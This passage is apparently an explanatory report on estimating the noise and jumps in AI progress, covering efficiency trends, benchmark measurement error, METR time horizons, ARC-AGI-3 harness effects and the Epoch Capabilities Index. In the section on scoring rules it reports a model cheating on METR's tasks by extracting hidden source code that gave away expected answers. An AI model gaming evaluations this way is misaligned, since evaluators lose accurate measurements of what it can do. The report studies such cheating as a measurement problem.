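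Whether algorithmic efficiency shows any trend depends on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that, for the same sequence of modern models, efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers. A forecaster estimating the chance of a jump next year should compare each year's methods with the previous year's, at the scale developers use.

### Better data

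The transformer may be a poor guide to recent years, when much of the progress came from data. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a million-fold in the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI finds it hard to believe that changes in design explain so much, because the two models are fairly similar. Millidge, in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), attributes most of the measured gain to cleaner, better-targeted and often synthetic data.

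Patel and Han (2026) tested this idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They compared GPT-2's model recipe with that of the later OLMo-2, and web text collected for training in 2019 with a far larger and more carefully filtered collection from 2025. The change in data explained most of the improvement, but they call it naive to conclude that work on models mattered much less.

Developers can improve data through many small steps, such as a better filter or a new source, and these would tend to produce smoother progress than a change of architecture. But Millidge sees signs that algorithms have begun to contribute more again, through reinforcement learning, new forms of attention and a new optimiser. If the source of progress keeps changing, the volatility of progress may change as well, and a stationary noise model would miss that change.

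Without a yearly series, a forecaster can borrow a ratio of noise to trend. For a technology improving threefold a year, Farmer and Lafond's two formulas give ratios of 0.5 and 0.8, and the rough series that includes the transformer gives 1 to 1.8. With Student noise with 3 degrees of freedom, the yearly chance of a three-year jump is about 0.1% at a ratio of 0.5 and 3% at 1.8. The efficiency data do not narrow that range much.

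### Publication lag and secrecy

Outsiders see a gain in efficiency only when a developer publishes the method or releases a model with a known amount of compute. Suppose a firm improves its methods exactly threefold every year but reveals them every third year. The public record shows two years without progress and then a 27-fold gain in the third, which is two years more progress than the trend predicts for one year. Over many cycles, the estimated noise-to-drift ratio is 1.4, although the true ratio is zero. The average rate is still correct, so an accurate estimate of the drift does not reveal that the volatility is an artefact.

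Differences between firms can also look like sudden progress. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the compute. Epoch AI notes that if this were a trend, efficiency would be growing by a factor of 5^12, or more than 200 million, a year. More likely, OpenAI already had more efficient methods than xAI when Grok 4 came out.

Missing models can make the estimated rate of progress too high or too low. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* notes that OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute. Including it would make the line at that level less steep. The critic in the comments expected missing proprietary models to make the estimated rate too low overall.

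Forecasters can correct for some of the lag by dating a gain to the first model known to have used it, instead of to the paper that describes it. They should also decide whose surprise they are estimating. If a firm improves a method steadily for three years, its engineers see no jump, but a government that sees only the finished model encounters all three years of progress at once and has less time to respond.

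## Separating measurement error from real movement in benchmarks

Forecasters usually judge what AI models can do from benchmarks, standard sets of tasks that researchers give to each new model. Every benchmark score contains measurement error, the gap between the recorded score and the model's actual capability. A forecaster who puts raw scores into the core formula counts this error as volatility and overestimates the chance of a jump.

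### How error inflates the volatility

Suppose each recorded level equals the true level plus an independent error with variance s². A yearly change is the difference between two levels, so it contains two errors:

recorded change = true change + this year's error − last year's error

The variance of the recorded changes is therefore K² + 2s². As with noise around a fixed trend, each error enters two successive changes with opposite signs. This gives the changes a covariance of −s² and a correlation of

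−s² ÷ (K² + 2s²)

The correlation is 0 with perfect measurement and −0.5 if the recorded surprises consist entirely of error.

If a series has a drift of 1.0 and a true volatility of 0.8, measurement errors with a standard deviation of 0.5 raise its recorded volatility to √(0.64 + 0.50) = 1.07. With normal noise, the yearly chance of a three-year jump then appears to be 0.25% instead of 0.009%, about 28 times too high.

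Forecasters can recover the true volatility in two ways. They can test the same models more than once to measure s, then subtract 2s² from the variance of the changes. Or they can use the recorded series alone:

K² = variance of two-year changes − variance of one-year changes

This works because a two-year change contains two years of real shocks but still only two measurement errors. In the example, 1.78 − 1.14 recovers the 0.64.

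The second method needs more data than any AI series has. The correlation in the example is −0.22, and distinguishing that from zero would take about 80 yearly changes. Real surprises that fade also produce a negative correlation, so the −0.52 in the training-compute record could come from release timing as well as from estimation errors. Autocorrelation in real progress can raise the correlation and hide measurement error. With Farmer and Lafond's θ of 0.63, the correlation in the example would be slightly positive, and the method would give an error estimate of zero.

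### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR publishes the best-known series for testing this correction. Its time horizon is the human working time of tasks that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. METR has about 230 tasks, mostly in software, which take people anywhere from a second to more than 20 hours. Each model typically attempts each task eight times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

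P(success) = 1 ÷ [1 + (t ÷ h)^β]

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was about 12 hours and the 80% horizon about 70 minutes, which implies a β of about 0.6. With β that low, overstating the success rate by five percentage points near 50% lengthens the estimated horizon by about 40%.

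In January 2026, METR put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a 95% interval from 170 to 729. The interval spans 2.1 doublings. Its length in years depends on the trend:

| Doubling time | Drift per year | Low end behind estimate | High end ahead of estimate | Whole interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (since 2024) | 2.84 | 0.22 years | 0.29 years | 0.5 years |
| 196 days (since 2019) | 1.29 | 0.49 years | 0.64 years | 1.1 years |

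In natural logarithms, the interval corresponds to a standard deviation s of 0.37. If two scores had independent errors of this size, the error in the change between them would have a standard deviation of 0.53. Even with no real surprises, this error would produce a noise-to-drift ratio of 0.18 on the faster trend and 0.41 on the slower one.

Comparisons between successive releases are much less reliable than yearly ones, because the error stays the same while the expected progress is smaller. In two months the faster trend adds 0.47 log units, which is less than the error of 0.53. METR warns against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best.

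The table applies the correction to four record holders from 2025. The expected changes use METR's 131-day doubling time since 2023, and the last column combines the published intervals of the two models.

| Change | Days | Recorded change | Expected change | Surprise | Error implied by intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to o3 | 51 | 0.70 | 0.27 | +0.43 | 0.40 |
| o3 to GPT-5 | 113 | 0.57 | 0.60 | −0.03 | 0.44 |
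| GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 0.40 | 0.58 | −0.18 | 0.52 |

The squared surprises average 0.07, while the intervals imply an error variance of 0.21. Subtracting the error variance from that average gives a negative K², which is impossible. With only three changes this could be luck, but there is also good reason to expect it, because all the models attempt the same tasks and a suite that happens to be too easy raises all their horizons together. METR notes that comparisons between models are somewhat more precise than the separate intervals suggest. If the errors of two models have a correlation of r, the error variance of the change is 2s²(1 − r) instead of 2s².

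Repeated measurements give a better estimate of the error that remains in a comparison. When METR moved to new testing software, it ran five models on the same tasks in both systems. GPT-4o's horizon fell by 35% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose by 34%, while the other three moved less. The spread implies an s of about 0.19. METR also revised the tasks, and the horizons of the five 2025 models in its comparison rose by an average of 23%. The differences left after removing that shared rise imply an s of about 0.10, which is probably too low because the old and new suites share most of their tasks.

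With an s between 0.10 and 0.37 and a doubling time of 131 days, measurement error adds little noise to a yearly series. It would raise a true noise-to-drift ratio of 0.8 to at most 0.84. An error that multiplies every model's score by the same factor has no effect on the ratio, because it cancels out of the logarithmic changes. One such error could come from how the human times are averaged, since a different method would lengthen them by about 25%, according to METR.

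The revision affected the drift because it moved the models' estimated horizons in different directions. It cut the horizons of two GPT-4 versions by 35% and 57% and raised those of the newer models. The doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 to 131 days, even though the models hardly changed.

### When the scoring rule decides the result

A standard deviation can't describe every kind of error. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. The estimated horizon depends on what METR does with such runs:

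| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Distance from first row at a four-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | – |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | 11 months |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – | over 18 months |

The highest and lowest figures are about a year and a half apart, although the model is the same in every row. METR doesn't consider any of them a robust measurement. Averaging them would make little sense, since they measure different things. A forecaster can use METR's standard rule for the whole series, then repeat the calculation with each of the other rules. Changing the rule between two models would create a false jump or hide a real one.

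METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models, based partly on its other benchmark scores and partly on the long-term trend. That is a sensible way to judge one model when the data are poor. But if evaluators regularly use the trend to decide which measurements to believe, the published series will look smoother than actual AI progress, and forecasters will underestimate the chance of a jump.

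Less dramatic choices also affect the results. In March 2026, METR examined how much its modelling assumptions could change recent results. The last column converts the effects into time, assuming a four-month doubling time.

| Change to the analysis | Effect on recent 50% horizons | Equivalent time |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting a mistake that flattened the curves | down by up to 20% | 1.3 months |
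| Other reasonable curve shapes | down by up to 35% | 2.5 months |
| Private tasks only (Claude Opus 4.6) | down 40%, from 11h59m to 7h11m | 3 months |
| Allowing for errors in human task times | down about 30%, possibly 0 to 60% | 2 months, possibly 0 to 5 |
| A different selection of tasks | often a factor of 2 either way | 4 months either way |

The effects overlap, so they don't add up. Correcting for most of them lowers the newest models' horizons more than the older ones', so they can make recent progress look faster than it was. Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is close to the upper end of the task suite, where few long tasks constrain the curve and failures on easy tasks can distort it. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures there flatten the whole curve and push its midpoint towards longer tasks. When METR replaced all of Opus 4.6's failures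 on tasks under 15 minutes with successes, its estimated horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the edited results were better.

The human times are also least reliable for long tasks. Only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more have measured times, and the rest rely on researchers' estimates. About 80% of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are probably too high, because extreme values in noisy data usually result partly from error.

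Because the error grows towards the end of the suite, a forecaster shouldn't use the same s for every model. It is better to subtract the two models' own error variances from each squared surprise, after allowing for the errors they share. The latest change, which is usually the one people most want to interpret, will then count for less.

### Which trend did the model depart from?

One Bayesian reanalysis of METR's task results fitted four curves for the growth of ability: a steady exponential, two that accelerate and one that levels off. All four fitted the data about equally well but gave very different forecasts, and adding METR's older results barely changed this. A time horizon that would count as a jump above the steady curve next year could therefore lie exactly on an accelerating one.

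In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, and estimated that growth had already begun to slow on 6 June 2025. Their curve's average squared error was 27, compared with 340 for METR's exponential.

That comparison favours the sigmoid because it measures errors in minutes. A 10% miss has a squared error of 225 on a 150-minute horizon but only 0.01 on a one-minute horizon. The last few models therefore almost entirely determine the fit, and the sigmoid has an extra parameter for fitting them. METR fitted its exponential to logarithms, so that equal percentage misses counted equally. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is unfair and say they want to show a plausible alternative, not to prove that progress is levelling off.

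Later results count against the paper's simple sigmoid. A sigmoid is at half its ceiling when growth begins to slow. The best horizon in the data at that point was about an hour and a half, so the ceiling should be only a few hours. Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours is far above that, and even METR's lowest corrected estimates for it are above five hours. The paper's more elaborate model, which multiplies a sigmoid for basic language ability by one for reasoning, has done better so far. Its forecast stays close to METR's until about July 2026. Testing it after that date requires reliable measurements of very long horizons, which are hard to get, as the results for GPT-5.6 Sol show.

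### How smooth progress can look like a leap

Even a perfectly accurate score can mislead if equal gains in capability don't produce equal gains in the score. In *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, Ududec treats a long task as a chain of steps that must all succeed, so the probability of completing the task is the product of the steps' success probabilities. In the simplest case, every step has the same failure rate f, and a task of n steps succeeds with probability (1 − f)^n.

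Suppose the failure rate halves every year, with no surprises at all:

| Year | Failure rate per step | Success on a 50-step task | Gain in points | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16% | 0.02% | – | 4 |
| 1 | 8% | 1.5% | 1.5 | 8 |
| 2 | 4% | 13% | 11 | 17 |
| 3 | 2% | 36% | 23 | 34 |
| 4 | 1% | 61% | 24 | 69 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 78% | 17 | 138 |

If we took the first year's gain of 1.5 points as the trend, we would find 7.5 years of progress in the second year, a jump of 6.5 years. Progress seems to slow in the last row. The final column, which resembles a time horizon, doubles every year.

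The usual transformation for a percentage score p is the logit, ln[p ÷ (1 − p)], which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. It helps near the top of this table, but gains in the early years still come out much larger than later ones. Here −ln(−ln p) gives an almost straight line, but a forecaster would know to choose it only if the task was a chain of equally difficult steps. No transformation can recover information from a score of exactly 0% or 100%.

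In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei and colleagues listed "emergent" abilities, which larger models had and smaller ones lacked. On many of these tasks, scores stayed near chance as models grew and then rose sharply, so the rise could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the metrics had created most of the leaps. More than 92% of the emergent abilities they examined on one large benchmark appeared under two metrics, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When they gave partial credit for arithmetic, the same family of models improved smoothly with size.

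Later work supports parts of both views. Du and colleagues (2024) compared models by how well they predicted text instead of by size. On some tasks, performance stayed at chance until prediction error fell below a threshold, even when the metric gave partial credit. Sinha and colleagues (2025), whom Ge and colleagues cite, found that shrinking gains in single-step accuracy can produce exponential growth in the length of task a model completes. Ududec fitted a more flexible version of the step model to METR's results. This version removed a pattern of errors shared by groups of models but left an unexplained pattern across tasks, so the chain of steps seems to be only part of the explanation.

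An artefact of scoring can still have real consequences. A company that can use only finished software gains nothing when the failure rate falls from 16% to 8%, but a great deal when it falls from 4% to 2%. All-or-nothing success may be the right measure of AI's effects on that company. But the forecaster has to model the curve from failure rate to success explicitly, because a stationary noise model fitted to years when success rates were flat would give almost no warning of a steep rise.

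### ARC-AGI-3 and the missing trend

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. When it came out in March 2026, the best AI score was about 0.5%. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Few benchmark scores have risen so quickly, but the rise can't be meaningfully expressed in years of progress because there was no earlier trend to compare it with.

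Testing older models wouldn't necessarily supply one. The rise from 0.5% to 62.7% is 4.8 in natural logarithms. If the best model a year before the launch would have scored 0.1%, the drift was 1.6 a year and the rise equals 3 years of progress. If it would have scored 0.4%, the drift was 0.22 a year and the rise equals almost 22 years. One or two lucky moves could account for the difference between 0.1% and 0.4%.

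Astra's score also depends on the harness, the software that presents the games to the model and manages its memory. The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. On the same day, ARC Prize reported 99.9% with a second harness that preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. With its reasoning setting at "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the second harness, above its best result on the standard one.

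News coverage widely compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the two scores come from different harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The change of harness accounts for the other 37 points, or 40% of the apparent gain. On the logit scale, it accounts for about two thirds, because that scale magnifies differences near 100%.

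Older models may also have been better than their scores suggested. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol went from 13.3% to 38.3% on the public games when it could keep its reasoning and condense its history. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but it already uses these settings in its own products. A series that switched from standard-harness scores to scores with these settings would show a jump in the year of the switch, although users already had that capability.

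### The objection that capability has no natural unit

Some critics think that fixing bad harnesses and all-or-nothing scoring wouldn't be enough, because capability has no unit, whereas training compute is measured in operations. A benchmark can show that one model is better than another without showing how much better. Any transformation that keeps the models in the same order fits that evidence equally well, but each gives a different volatility. Combining many tests, as the ECI does, doesn't solve this, because the distances between models on the index depend on an assumed curve relating capability to score.

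The size of a jump in time horizon depends on whether it is measured in hours or logarithms, even though hours look like a more natural unit. The increase from about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 hours for Opus 4.6 was larger than all earlier progress combined when measured in hours, but little more than one doubling on a logarithmic scale. The time humans take on a task also depends on which humans do it. Horizons vary between domains too, and METR found them 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software.

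The best reply is that a jump of J years is measured in time, so it doesn't require a unit of capability. If this year's best model reaches a level that people had expected in three years, it is three years early, whether they express that level in minutes, logarithms or percentage points. Constant differences between domains don't matter either. If the time horizons in two domains differ 50-fold but double equally often, a jump by the same factor equals the same number of years in both.

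However, this reply requires an expected date for the new level. A record lies beyond all past data, so forecasters get the date by extending a trend, and a trend that is straight on one scale is curved on another. They can choose the scale on which past forecasts worked best, but they shouldn't adjust it freely until the past trend looks straight, because that would remove real jumps along with the artefacts. If two reasonable scales give a 1% and a 5% chance of a three-year jump, forecasters should report that range. The objection rules out a single precise probability for capability in general, but it is much weaker against an estimate for a concrete threshold, such as completing a particular kind of work.

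### A checklist for cleaning a series

1. Use one version of the test, one harness and one scoring rule throughout. If any of them changes, run several old models on both versions and remove the shift.
2. Leave out scores so close to the floor or ceiling that a few tasks could change the trend.
3. Choose the scale before looking at the size of the jumps, and repeat the calculation on a second reasonable scale.
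4. Compare scores a year apart instead of from one release to the next. Use each year's actual best model, because a running record retains lucky scores until someone beats them.
5. Estimate s from repeated measurements of the same models. If only published intervals are available, allow for errors that the models share.
6. Subtract the error variance from the variance of the changes. If the result is negative, report that the data can't distinguish the volatility from zero and give an upper limit.
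7. Check whether successive changes have a negative correlation, but don't treat it as proof of measurement error, since real surprises that fade produce it too.
8. Calculate the probability of a jump separately under each defensible treatment of disputed runs.
9. If the benchmark has no trend from before the rise, report the rise in its own units and don't convert it into years.

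## Testing whether AI progress is unusually noisy

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks, is the best single series for comparing AI's noise with that of older technologies. Since September 2024 its noise-to-drift ratio has been about 0.3. The fastest-improving technologies in Farmer and Lafond's data, such as transistors and DNA sequencing, have ratios of 0.5 to 1.0. This suggests that AI progress is unusually smooth, but the 0.3 comes from less than two years of data, and other reasonable ways of calculating the ratio from the same index give values from 0.1 to 0.8.

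### How Epoch AI builds the index

Every benchmark in the index has its own logistic curve, which Epoch AI fits to the scores of real models. In its simplest form the curve is

expected score = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−slope × (ECI − difficulty))]

A benchmark's difficulty is the ECI at which a model should score 50%. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ECI of 150 should score 50%, and one at 164, about a year of progress later, should score 80%. If the slope were 0.3, the second model would score 98.5%, and the benchmark would no longer separate the best models.

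Epoch AI estimates all the models and benchmarks together, and includes a model only if it has results on at least four benchmarks. The units are arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon. At 14 points a year, the time horizon would double about every four months, close to METR's estimate of 131 days. This correspondence also makes it more reasonable to compare the index with other technologies, because each point then represents a roughly constant percentage gain in time horizon, just as a step in the logarithm of cost represents a constant percentage change in cost.

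Because the scores are fitted jointly, new results can change old scores. In an earlier table from Epoch AI, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0. By September 2026 the order had reversed, with GPT-5.2 ahead by 153.3 to 153.1. A forecaster who adds each new score to an old copy of the table will mix these revisions with real progress.

### Fitting the line

In data from 1 September 2026, Epoch AI lists 13 reasoning models that had the highest ECI when they were released. Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer. The 90% intervals reflect how much the scores vary when Epoch AI refits the index to 500 resampled versions of the data. GPT-5 has no interval because its score is held fixed to set the scale.

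| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval | Gap from line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 12 Sep 2024 | 136.6 | 133.0–138.0 | −0.7 |
| o1 | 17 Dec 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9–143.7 | +1.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 Mar 2025 | 144.6 | 142.6–147.3 | −0.4 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 147.1 | 145.3–148.5 | +1.4 |
| o3-pro | 10 Jun 2025 | 147.5 | 146.0–151.3 | −0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 150.0 | – | −0.1 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 7 Oct 2025 | 150.3 | 148.9–152.5 | −2.2 |
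| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3–155.1 | −1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 Dec 2025 | 155.1 | 153.0–157.2 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 5 Feb 2026 | 156.2 | 153.7–159.7 | −0.9 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 5 Mar 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1–161.2 | +0.3 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | 23 Apr 2026 | 161.7 | 159.0–164.9 | +1.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3–165.8 | +0.5 |

The least-squares line through these points is

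ECI = 137.3 + 14.2 × years since 12 September 2024

The squared gaps add up to 14.7. Dividing by 11 (13 points minus the two fitted constants) and taking the square root gives a scatter of 1.16 points, or one month of progress. GPT-5 Pro, the point farthest from the line, is less than two months behind it.

### Fitting the random walk

The models came out at irregular intervals, so the formula for the volatility has to divide each squared surprise by the length of its gap in years:

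K² = sum of [(change − drift × gap)² ÷ gap] ÷ (number of changes − 1)

The drift is the total gain of 25.8 points divided by 1.74 years, or 14.9 points a year. Between o1-mini and o1, the record rose by 6.0 points in 0.263 years, compared with the 3.9 expected from the drift. Squaring the 2.1-point surprise gives 4.5, and dividing by 0.263 gives 17.2. The same calculation for all 12 changes gives a total of 232.8. Dividing that by 11 gives a K² of 21.2, so K is 4.6 points a year. The noise-to-drift ratio is 4.6 ÷ 14.9 = 0.31, with a 90% interval from 0.23 to 0.48 if the model is right and the drift is known.

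There are signs that the volatility estimate of 4.6 isn't right. OpenAI released o3 only 16 days after Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and that gap alone accounts for almost a third of the 232.8. A volatility of 4.6 also implies that half-yearly gains should vary by about 3.3 points around their average. Measured every six months from 12 September 2024, the record gained 6.0, 7.3 and 8.6 points, which vary by only 1.3. Large gains also tend to be followed by small ones, with a correlation of about −0.5 between neighbouring surprises, much as in the training-compute record. All of this suggests that the record fluctuates around a fixed trend.

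Much of that noise could be measurement error. The intervals in the table imply a typical error of about 1.4 points per score, more than the 1.16 points by which the scores miss the line. If the errors were independent, they would produce an average squared surprise of about 4.0 between successive records, but the observed average is 2.6. Subtracting 4.0 from 2.6, as in the correction for benchmarks, leaves a negative variance, so we can't conclude from the data since September 2024 that lasting volatility is above zero.

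### Why 0.3 may be too low

The same index gives very different ratios with other dates and intervals. The last column below is the yearly chance of a one-year jump, using a Student distribution and allowing for uncertainty in the drift.

| Measurement | Drift | Volatility | Ratio | Jump of 1 year or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every record, Sep 2024 to Jun 2026 | 14.9 | 4.6 | 0.31 | 1.3% |
| Every six months, Sep 2024 to Mar 2026 | 14.6 | 1.8 | 0.12 | 1.2% |
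| Every record, Mar 2023 to Jun 2026 | 11.2 | 5.3 | 0.47 | 4% |
| Each 14 March, 2023 to 2026 | 10.8 | 9.1 | 0.84 | 21% |
| Each 30 June, 2023 to 2026 | 12.1 | 7.3 | 0.60 | 14% |
| Each 12 September, 2023 to 2026 | 14.3 | 4.3 | 0.30 | 5% |

Starting with GPT-4 in March 2023 instead of o1-mini in September 2024 raises the ratio from 0.31 to 0.47, almost exactly the figure for transistors. In the year after GPT-4's release, only Claude 3 Opus beat it, and only by 0.3 points. The series that starts with o1-mini leaves out both that stall and the leap to the first reasoning models, because it begins after the leap. Analysts have a good reason to start there if they want to measure the current rate of progress, but a window chosen to follow one steady trend will look smooth.

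The yearly rows are closest to the way Farmer and Lafond measured other technologies, and they are nearly useless here. Each has only three changes. Moving the measuring date from March to September cuts the ratio from 0.84 to 0.30, mostly because of where the stall falls. (The September row uses the later score for GPT-6 Astra, which comes from a newer edition of the index.)

The scatter also leaves out runs of bad luck, because the fit includes only models that set a record. Between 9 June and 1 September 2026, no model in Epoch AI's data beat Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 161.1 in July and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 161.6, both below the record and below the fitted line. By 1 September the line had risen to 165.2, so the record was 2.7 points below it, further than any of the 13 models in the fit.

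Error shared across models also hides noise. All scores above 150 depend on the same few hard benchmarks and on the distance between the two anchor models. If the scale is too stretched at the top, every recent model scores too high, which changes the slope but barely affects the scatter. Fable 5's interval alone is consistent with progress of 11 to 19 points a year since GPT-5, so a real surge or slowdown within that range could go unnoticed.

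### Were reasoning models a jump?

The arrival of reasoning models in late 2024 is the best candidate for a jump in the index. When OpenAI released o1, Epoch AI's trend for non-reasoning models stood at 134.3, and o1 scored 142.7. Its lead of 8.4 points is worth very different amounts of time on different baselines:

| Baseline | Rate per year | o1's lead | Lead in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line through the five records before September 2024 | 2.3 | 12.9 | 5.6 |
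| Epoch AI's non-reasoning line | 6.4 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| The same line without GPT-4 | 10.8 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| Non-reasoning line, with the lead converted at the later rate | 14.2 | 8.4 | 0.6 |
| Reasoning line | 14.2 | 1.6 | 0.1 |

A forecaster in the summer of 2024 would have had only the first baseline and, by that measure, would have seen more than five years of progress within months. But that baseline was weak, since it had only five points and began with a long stall. The non-reasoning trend is better supported, but it relies on hindsight, since half its models came out after o1-mini. It also depends heavily on GPT-4, whose score has a 90% interval more than nine points wide. Without GPT-4, the old rate rises from 6.4 to 10.8 points a year, and the speed-up from reasoning models shrinks from 2.2-fold to 1.3-fold.

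On Epoch AI's two lines, the 8.4 points divide into a change of level and a change of speed. The reasoning line was already 4.7 points above the other line on the day o1-mini appeared. The steeper slope added 2.1 points over the next three months, and o1 was 1.6 points above the reasoning line. Reasoning models therefore brought a one-off jump of 4.7 points, equal to about nine months of progress at the old rate, followed by a lasting increase in speed. The increase in speed ended up mattering far more. By June 2026, the gap between the two lines, extended at their old slopes, was about 18 points.

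It is unclear whether the acceleration began with reasoning models. In its earlier study, Epoch AI fitted two connected lines to the record and chose the meeting point that best fit the data. That point was 8 April 2024, with slopes of 8.3 points a year before and 15.5 after. The 90% interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024, which is before OpenAI released any reasoning model. The early date could partly result from forcing the lines to meet, because the fit can then show a sudden jump only as a slope that steepens before the jump. But developers may also have begun to improve their training methods before they sold the results as reasoning models.

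### Eight curves and four measures

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested the speed-up more thoroughly. It compared eight curves on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index from WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks. The simplest was a single straight line. Another had separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, and the most extreme was a hyperbola that reaches infinity on a finite date.

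A flexible curve can always fit the past better than a simple one, so the researchers judged the curves by their forecasts. They fitted each curve to the data up to a certain date, predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. The main measure was the typical forecast error over the next six months. They also prepared the data in four ways, for example by including major releases that set no record, and checked whether dropping individual observations changed which curve forecast best.

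Progress had sped up on three of the four measures. Across those three, the two separate lines gave the best forecasts, with a one-off jump between them and a slope two to three times steeper after it. Several smoothly accelerating curves did nearly as well on individual measures, so the study couldn't establish the exact growth rate. The choice between lines and curves strongly affects a jump estimate, because late 2024 contained a jump and a break in the trend only if progress follows the two lines.

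WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single line forecast its scores best. Models get only five attempts to submit working code for each task and can't use outside tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in training. The result may also reflect a lack of data, since the series has only about a year of scores from before reasoning models. Still, the three measures that sped up emphasize programming and mathematics, where a computer can check answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that the acceleration may be less general than it looks.

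All eight curves treat surprises as temporary noise around some underlying path, so a run of good results looks like a change in the path. None of them is a random walk, in which such runs happen by chance. The record rose by 7.0 points a year from GPT-4 to o1-mini and by 14.9 from o1-mini to Claude Fable 5. In a random walk with constant drift and the full record's volatility of 5.3, the difference in growth rate between two such periods has a standard error of 5.9 points a year. A difference at least as large as the observed 7.9, in either direction, would arise by chance about one time in five, even before allowing for analysts having chosen the dividing date after seeing the scores.

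Still, the acceleration is probably real. It also appears in METR's measure, and the steady half-yearly gains since September 2024 don't look much like a random walk. But calling the evidence for it strong depends partly on assuming that surprises fade, and that assumption also makes AI progress look smooth.

### The newest records

Two later models test that assumption. OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Astra scored 169, and Fable 5.2 set a new record of 174 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*). The table compares both scores with forecasts from the 13 earlier records. The last two columns give the chance of a score at least that high.

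| Model | Score | Line on that date | Ahead of the line | Chance if noise fades | Chance under a random walk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 169 | 165.3 | 3.7 points, 3 months | 1% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | 167.9 | 6.1 points, 5 months | 1 in 1,700 | 7% |

Under the fixed-line model, the forecast error for Fable 5.2 has a standard deviation of 1.4 points, which combines the scatter around the line with uncertainty about the line itself. Fable 5.2 scored 4.3 standard deviations above the line. The random walk model starts from Claude Fable 5's score of 162.5 and adds five months of drift, which gives a forecast of 168.7 with a standard deviation of 3.3. Fable 5.2 scored 1.6 standard deviations above that forecast, which is unremarkable.

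The new score is therefore about 50 times more likely under the random walk than under the fixed line. That is considerable evidence against the very smooth progress suggested by the first 13 models, but two things weaken it. Epoch AI had just switched to a Bayesian scoring method, which moved scores by about one point on average for models stronger than GPT-4. If Fable 5.2's score were one point lower, the factor would fall from 50 to 20. The random walk's volatility of 4.6 also includes measurement error from short gaps between releases. With the volatility of 1.8 from the half-yearly figures, Fable 5.2's score would be about four standard deviations above the expected value even under the random walk.

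Epoch AI's forecast band allows larger deviations than the simple line. It refits the trend to each of the 500 resampled versions of the index, so it includes much of the uncertainty in the scale. On 9 November its 90% range ran from 164.4 to 173.9. Fable 5.2 was so close to the upper edge that rounding alone could put it on either side, while Astra was well inside the range.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since matched Fable 5.2 on the ECI, according to Zvi's weekly newsletter, *AI #195*. Two developers' models scoring 174 makes a fluke in one model's tests less likely, but it doesn't rule out a shared error at the top of the scale. It also can't show whether the frontier has moved to a permanently higher level or a faster trend. Bogaart and colleagues say AI's contributions to AI research could speed up progress, but they call Fable's score "just one data point".

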